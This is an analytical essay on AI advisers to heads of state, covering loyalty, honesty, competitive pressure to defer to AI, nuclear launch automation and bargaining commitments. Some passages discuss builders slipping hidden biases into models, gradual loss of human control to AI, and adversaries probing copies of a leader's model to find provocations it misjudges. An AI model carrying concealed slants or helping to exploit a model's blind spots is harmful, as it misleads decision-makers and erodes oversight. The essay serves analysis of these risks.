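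A dictator can be safer with a mediocre vizier than an able one. Suppose 40% of rivals are strong, and a plot with the vizier's help succeeds 80% of the time if the rival is strong and 10% if the rival is weak. A vizier joins only if the plot will probably succeed. A mediocre vizier can't tell strong rivals from weak ones, and therefore puts the chance of success at 38% and stays loyal. An able vizier joins only the strong rivals, so the dictator loses power 32% of the time. The mediocre vizier would be safer even if that vizier's bad advice brought the dictator down 15% of the time. If only 10% of rivals were strong, an able vizier would bring the dictator down just 8% of the time, and the dictator should hire the better adviser.

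An AI system could be as able as the best vizier, and a rival couldn't bribe it. If it had no goals of its own, which developers can't yet guarantee, it could give the dictator good advice without the risk that it would betray them. But someone has to run the system, so the dictator could still be betrayed by a technician they may hardly know. A technician who can read the dictator's questions will notice when the dictator starts asking every night which generals are loyal. The technician can then tell when a plot is likely to work, as an able vizier could, and can also change the system's answers.

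The dictator is still somewhat better off. A vizier's advice is limited by the vizier's ability, but a loyal technician of modest talent can run an excellent model that other people built. The dictator could install it on a private machine, or have two teams run different models and compare the results. But the dictator can't easily check whether the builders gave the model a hidden bias. AI therefore reduces the need to choose between loyalty and competence in the staff who run the system, but makes the dictator depend on its builders.

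Elected leaders have a milder version of this problem. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Claude was then the only large language model in Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that replacing it on classified networks was hard, and said the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model.

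NSPM-11 addresses the same fear by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a customer of a technology it didn't design and can't replicate. Nguyen also notes that the memorandum doesn't settle who has the authority to limit the technology's use.

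A company that refuses openly threatens a president's judgment much less than one that shapes the model's answers. Rules against changing a model after delivery don't cover tendencies it already had, such as a tendency to recommend escalation. The memorandum prohibits systems that "embed ideological bias", but the administration decides what counts as bias, and it will probably notice a slant against its own views sooner than one that favours them.

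### Would AI tell a dictator the truth?

Dictators have the most to gain from an honest adviser, because they have the fewest other ways to learn about their mistakes. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI will make this problem worse. Democratic leaders can learn from elections, courts and a free press that a policy is failing. Dictators who have suppressed these may hope to learn it from AI instead, but the AI is trained on data that fear and earlier decisions have already distorted, so its output repeats the regime's assumptions and makes them seem objective. If police search one neighbourhood more than others because they distrust its residents, they will find more offences there, and software trained on the records will direct them back to it.

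Military reports could mislead a dictator in the same way. Suppose 60 of an army's 100 brigades are ready to fight, and 30 of the other 40 falsely report that they are. A system that learns from the reports will count 90 as ready. It will also predict next month's reports almost perfectly, so it will seem very accurate until a war starts.

Censorship has a similar effect on language software. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared software trained on the censored Baidu encyclopedia with software trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu associated words such as "democracy" with less favourable adjectives.

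A general who admits that a brigade can't fight may lose a job or worse, but software can't be punished for reporting it. Software can also use evidence that doesn't come from generals. If a system compared the brigades' claims with fuel deliveries and satellite images of their exercises, and exposed 24 of the 30 false claims, its estimate would fall from 90 to 66, which is close to the truth. Farrell and his colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where the only data come from frightened people, as with public opinion, and weaker for things that sensors can measure.

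But people still build the system, and they may be afraid. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission through which Xi Jinping controls the military. The official reason was corruption. An engineer whose software suggested that one of Xi's favourite generals was lying would have to decide carefully whether to report the result or correct it as an error. A dictator who questioned the system alone would get its answers without an engineer deciding whether to pass them on, but the chatbot would still tend to agree with him.

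### What is known about China

China's government wants AI in military command, but the public evidence is mostly about lower levels of command. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a request from the Chinese military for software to model decisions by battalion and company commanders, who lead hundreds of soldiers. A Chinese company also markets a system that combines intelligence to support commanders' decisions. The official Chinese statement on computer-assisted command that the paper quotes is about responding to emergencies such as disasters.

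The Russian statement that Probasco and colleagues quote is much bolder. It describes a future in which AI ensures almost complete impartiality in political and military decisions and removes the human factor entirely. Probasco and colleagues reply that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do will always remain. The statement is an aspiration, but it shows why AI could appeal to leaders who see their subordinates as the main source of error.

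In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's foreign ministry was using an early AI system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences to assess the risks of investments abroad. Diplomats still made the decisions. The newspaper's headline described AI as "immune to fear or favour", and defenders of AI say the same in reply to Farrell and his colleagues. The system predates modern chatbots, and how the ministry uses AI now is largely secret.

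Military researchers have gone further in simulations. Reuters reported in 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* described an "AI commander" at a college of China's National Defence University that acted as supreme commander in large computer war games. Its creators confined it to the laboratory because Communist Party rules reserve command of the armed forces for the Party's leaders.

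This rule protects Xi's formal authority, much as the American memorandum protects the president's, but it doesn't stop officers from using AI to prepare the options that reach him. China's 2023 requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" applies to services offered to the public, not to systems the government uses internally. Xi could therefore use a model that gives franker answers than public chatbots are allowed to give, but there is no public evidence that he does.

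## Do rivals force a leader's hand?

American and Chinese leaders can't see how much AI influences each other's decisions, and each may assume that the other relies on it more. A president who would rather keep AI advisory might therefore defer to it anyway, for fear of falling behind. The argument goes as follows:

1. AI analysis gives a leader an advantage over rivals who don't use it.
2. The advantage grows as people spend less time reviewing the AI's output.
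3. Some rival will take that advantage.
4. A leader who doesn't do the same will lose.

If all four claims are true, a leader's own preferences hardly matter.

In January 2026 Erskine and Miller wrote that more direct contributions by AI to decisions on war were "imminent and inevitable", though they also called this prediction speculative. They reasoned that people already use AI for decisions in many other fields, that it would be useful for judging threats, and that states feel they have to keep up with their adversaries. They also noted that technology companies now make money from supplying it. But their prediction could come true without any deference, because a president who reads an AI forecast and then ignores it has still received a contribution from AI.

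*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full argument. It describes how people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover by machines. Countries that rely on people for defence would fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Politicians would still officially make the decisions but look to AI for more and more of the answers, and those who resisted such pressures would eventually lose their positions to those who didn't.

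### How quickly can governments use AI's advantage?

AI gives leaders a real advantage in ordinary forecasting and a smaller one in predicting the results of their own moves, but governments may take a long time to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the largest effects to take decades because organisations and laws have to change first, and they argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect gives two of their examples: hospital systems for predicting sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

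Crises are full of unusual situations too, but the American military hasn't been slow to adopt AI. Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies two years after ChatGPT appeared, and less than a year and a half later American forces were using Maven to help hit 1,000 targets in a day. A leader can move faster still, because asking a chatbot for advice doesn't require an organisation to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is probably a better guide to how soon a foreign ministry will reorganise around AI than to how soon its minister will consult it.

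The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicted that AI would not become much better than people at geopolitical forecasting. AI has since matched the best human forecasters without surpassing them, but few governments get their advice from forecasters that good. A leader advised by ordinary officials is probably already at a disadvantage against a rival with an excellent AI forecaster.

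### Minutes and days

Whether reducing human review brings an advantage depends on how long a decision can wait. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, while malicious software can spread through a network in seconds. People can't approve each response to a cyberattack in time, so competition forces defenders to delegate by letting software block traffic under rules they set beforehand.

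Decisions to go to war usually take much longer. President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before he announced the blockade of Cuba. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition waited more than five months to attack. If Kennedy's staff had needed six hours to check an AI system's analysis, the check would have taken about 4% of those six days, and a rival who skipped it would have gained very little.

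Leaders sometimes rush when nothing forces them to. On 4 August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours of reports that its boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time in three days. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Waiting a day would have done no military harm, but Johnson was three months from an election and wanted to look firm. An AI system that analysed the reports in minutes would have helped him only if it had made him doubt them.

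Even when minutes matter, a government can use AI's speed to give people more time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe a hope that AI will make warnings of nuclear attack earlier and more accurate. If analysts needed ten minutes to confirm a launch and AI needed two, the president would have eight more minutes to think.

Those minutes are valuable because most warnings of nuclear attack are false. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a computer error. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every ten years and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about 1% of alarms will be real. But in a month so tense that the chance of an attack is one in 20, an alarm from the same system would have about an 86% chance of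 being real. A leader therefore needs to know how tense relations are as well as how reliable the system is, and may have information about the other side that the system lacks.

### Officials slow down when AI takes charge

The competitive argument assumes that giving AI more authority makes a government faster. In his paper "Bolts from the blue", Christopher Whyte, who studies national security at Virginia Commonwealth University, tested how officials behave when AI has more authority. According to the university's Wilder School, the study used two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some used AI to help them decide, and some worked with an AI that had authority to make decisions itself.

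When the AI was in charge of several parts of the task, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. Whyte thinks people are unsure what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible, and that these doubts build on each other. He doesn't expect familiarity alone to remove them.

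If a system chooses a response in ten minutes but uneasy officials spend three hours looking for more intelligence before they let it go ahead, their government will act later than one whose officials took two hours to decide with AI's help. The first government would act sooner if its officials hesitated only briefly, and it could prevent the delay by taking away their power to intervene. But officials who can intervene probably will, so a government may have to give up almost all human control before it gains much speed.

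Another of Whyte's studies tested how people respond when attackers use AI. The VCU Wilder School reports that almost 700 emergency and security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. They faced human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, or an attack directed by an AI program. Those who faced the AI-directed attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more information. Experience and education influenced how people responded to the AI-assisted hackers but made no difference against the AI-directed attack.

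A rival's AI made most of the professionals more cautious, but a small group took risks and ignored their training. This group already believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession. A leader who accepts the competitive argument may well share the belief that AI will change everything. The study didn't ask anyone whether to adopt AI, so it tests the competitive argument only indirectly.

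AI can also slow leaders down by making them doubt what they see. The Taiwan exercise that Chivvis and Kavanagh ran for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest by Chinese security forces. Doubt about whether it was real could delay decisions in Washington while the public and Congress demanded a tougher response. Proof that it was fake might come too late to calm them. The leader would then have taken longer to decide and have less freedom to choose.

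### Help with understanding an enemy

In a slow crisis, a leader's biggest advantage may be understanding the other side well. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a paper on this by the political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler. They think AI could offer an unemotional view, analyse more data and help leaders work out an adversary's possible motives. But it can't feel fear or trust, and they want it to complement human judgment, not replace it.

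During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional letter on 26 October 1962 offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. An AI system could have quickly set out possible explanations for the new demand, such as pressure from Khrushchev's colleagues or a belief that he could get a better deal. Kennedy would still have had to decide whether Khrushchev was as frightened as Kennedy himself was.

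Predicting what a frightened person will do matters more here than feeling fear, and current AI systems may be quite good at such predictions. The stronger reason to keep Kennedy involved is that Khrushchev was negotiating with him. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had to believe that Kennedy would keep both promises, and a machine's assessment of Khrushchev could not have given him that confidence.

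But having days to decide doesn't guarantee good judgment. *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (2026) argues that AI forecasts can both predict possible futures and change how people imagine and interpret them. A president with six days could read hundreds of simulated versions of the crisis. If nearly all of them ended in war, the president might see war as unavoidable, even if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

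### Have rivals taken the advantage?

Governments have publicly rejected automating decisions to use nuclear weapons, where leaders have the least time. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of these decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi did the same in November 2024. In September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a document from a summit in Seoul that called for human control over nuclear decisions. Erskine and Miller find very little desire anywhere to automate these decisions fully.

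The agreement between Biden and Xi is a political statement, not a treaty, and has no inspections to enforce it. Biden left office two months later, but in January 2026 Erskine and Miller still counted the agreement as evidence of an international consensus. President Trump's NSPM-11 is consistent with it because it keeps machines out of the chain of command. But Russia joined none of these statements, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that its sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system found them and could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a bunker, so even Dead Hand left the final decision to a person.

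Promises that nobody can check may still hold if breaking them would hurt the country that broke them. Suppose that automating nuclear launches would win a country one more crisis in 20, and that a win is worth 10. The average gain is 0.5 per crisis. If automation also adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an accidental nuclear war, which counts as a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 1. Unless a rival's decision to automate would at least double the gain, the country should refuse to automate whatever the rival does, and its leader doesn't need to trust the rival's promise.

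These promises don't cover most decisions about war. Erskine and Miller note that international talks on military AI have focused on weapons and have hardly considered systems that advise leaders on whether to fight. Governments have also refused limits that might put them at a disadvantage. A president who worries about a rival's AI adviser therefore has no agreement to rely on. Even if there were one, the president could not verify it, because the rival would use the adviser in private meetings.

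Fear of a rival can push a leader towards AI even if the rival is doing little. Erskine and Miller argue that technology companies encourage such fear because they profit from it. Google cited global competition for leadership in AI when, in February 2025, it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI told the American government that the race would effectively be over if the company could not train its models on copyrighted material. Erskine and Miller also cite research finding that Chinese public discussion of AI rarely describes a contest between civilisations the way Western politicians and companies do. China could be competing just as hard without saying so, but an American president should be wary of relying on an AI supplier's claim that it is.

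### Would a leader who refused AI lose?

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about companies. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster competitor and eventually close. They apply the same reasoning to states, but states rarely disappear because of poor decisions, and national leaders mostly lose their jobs for other reasons.

Suppose AI raises a leader's chance of handling a serious crisis well from 60% to 65%, and the leader faces three such crises. Refusing AI then has about a 14% chance of changing the result of at least one, so about six in seven leaders who refused it would have done no better by accepting. Voters and rivals would therefore find it very hard to tell which leaders had done worse by refusing, and a leader who openly deferred to a machine might lose votes for that alone.

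The pressure is much stronger in a long war, where small advantages in finding targets or moving supplies add up over thousands of decisions. If two armies each make 1,000 such decisions, and one has a 65% chance of getting each right while the other has a 60% chance, the first will almost certainly make more correct decisions overall. But officers and staff make these decisions, so a president can be under real pressure to let the army use AI while facing very little to let AI decide whether the army fights.

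### The value of tied hands

Competition could make deference useful for a different reason, even if the AI's advice were no better than the president's own judgment. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that people can gain in a negotiation by losing the freedom to give way. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third person that will lose the buyer $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

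In the blockade, suppose the hostile navy gains 1 if it fires on the escorts and the Americans back down, but loses 3 if they hit back. It will fire if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 25%. The navy will therefore fire if it puts that chance at 15% when the president decides, but hold back if the president has credibly promised to follow an AI system that would recommend retaliation 60% of the time. In that case, the promise deters the attack and the president doesn't have to retaliate.

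Schelling's buyer succeeds only because the seller can see the bet and can't get it cancelled. A leader who defers to AI in secret gains no such bargaining advantage. A public promise to defer is also weak if the leader can override the system, because the other side can wait for the leader to do so. The promise is more believable if overriding the system would be politically damaging at home. Schelling describes how American negotiators can hold firm when Congress has limited what they may concede. A published AI recommendation could similarly help a president negotiate abroad, even one who resents such technocratic constraints at home.

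Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more extreme form of this idea. In September 2023 they asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the first version of the scenario, President Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the second, he explicitly threatens to use nuclear weapons. About half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically.

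When the launch was automatic, the average estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons was about 12 percentage points higher, and the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. An explicit threat of either kind also raised the share who thought nuclear use was likely if NATO crossed the line, from 35% after the vague warning to 56%.

Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public, using milder wording about the computer's control, and then with 117 members of parliament. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, though the results were not entirely consistent. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real leader would find hard to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such systems. Their experiments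 show why a leader might be tempted to automate a nuclear threat, but not that a promise to follow an AI adviser would work as well.

Committing in advance can also go badly wrong. Schelling warned that two negotiators who commit themselves to incompatible positions may reach no agreement. If two leaders had each promised to follow a system, and each system independently recommended standing firm 70% of the time, both would stand firm in 49% of crises. A system with a 2% chance each week of wrongly recommending an attack would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a ten-week blockade. An article in War on the Rocks argues that speed, reduced human control and disinformation add randomness to nuclear crises. Some risk of losing control can frighten an opponent into giving way, but a leader can't easily choose how large that risk is.

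### How to deceive a leader who follows a model

If a leader is known to follow a particular model, rivals can also use it to study that leader's decisions in advance. If the model is on sale or has been publicly released, a hostile government can describe a blockade to its own copy, ask what the president should do, and then change the details. It may find that the model recommends retaliation if its navy turns back 12 ships but not if it turns back 11, and plan the blockade to stay below that threshold.

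A good record in forecasting tournaments offers little protection against an enemy who can test provocations on a copy of the model, because tournaments don't choose questions to exploit a forecaster's weaknesses. Suppose the model mistakes 1% of dangerous provocations for harmless ones. An enemy who chose a provocation at random would rarely fool it, but one who tried 1,000 on a copy would find about ten that worked and could use the best of them.

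A rival's copy of the president's AI model would lack the president's secret intelligence, so it might give different answers. Testing the copy can also mislead the rival if the model behaves differently under a deadline, as one did in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. A president can make prediction harder by consulting several models and not saying which one matters most. Erskine and Miller expect American agencies to develop their own systems, which might give the president conflicting recommendations. They worry that this will make AI advice harder to understand, but it would also make the president harder to predict. That unpredictability would also weaken the president's commitment to follow the AI's advice, because an enemy who can't tell what the system will recommend has less reason to fear it.

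Enemies could also interfere with the system or the information it uses. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many experienced players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. A leader who depends on an AI system for decisions about war gives opponents a similar reason to attack that system early in a crisis.

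Governments have misled themselves without being deceived by an enemy. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials gave it mostly information that confirmed their fears. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer. A leader who wanted to reassure the Soviet Union would have needed to know what information officials were giving the program.

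### Which decisions does competition reach?

The pressure to give up human review varies with the time available:

| Decision | Time available | What competition favours |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a cyberattack or shooting down a missile | Seconds to minutes | Delegation under rules that people set beforehand |
| Responding to a warning of nuclear attack | Minutes | AI for detecting an attack, with a person deciding whether to launch |
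| Retaliating for an attack on ships or bases | Hours to days | Faster staff work, with time for checks |
| Starting a war or negotiating peace | Usually days to months | Consultation |

Decisions made in seconds can start a war before anyone has decided to fight one. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which unmanned underwater vehicles from two countries meet. One fires a warning shot, the other can't recognise it as a warning, and the encounter escalates into war. No leader in this scenario has asked an AI for advice, so none has deferred to it.

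The escorts in the blockade could face the same problem. A president might spend a day and a half deciding whether to send them, with human advisers checking every AI forecast, and then send ships whose automated defences respond to a drone within seconds. Competition gives the president a good reason to let those defences act quickly, but the president can still decide beforehand what they may fire at and how close to the other navy the ships should sail.
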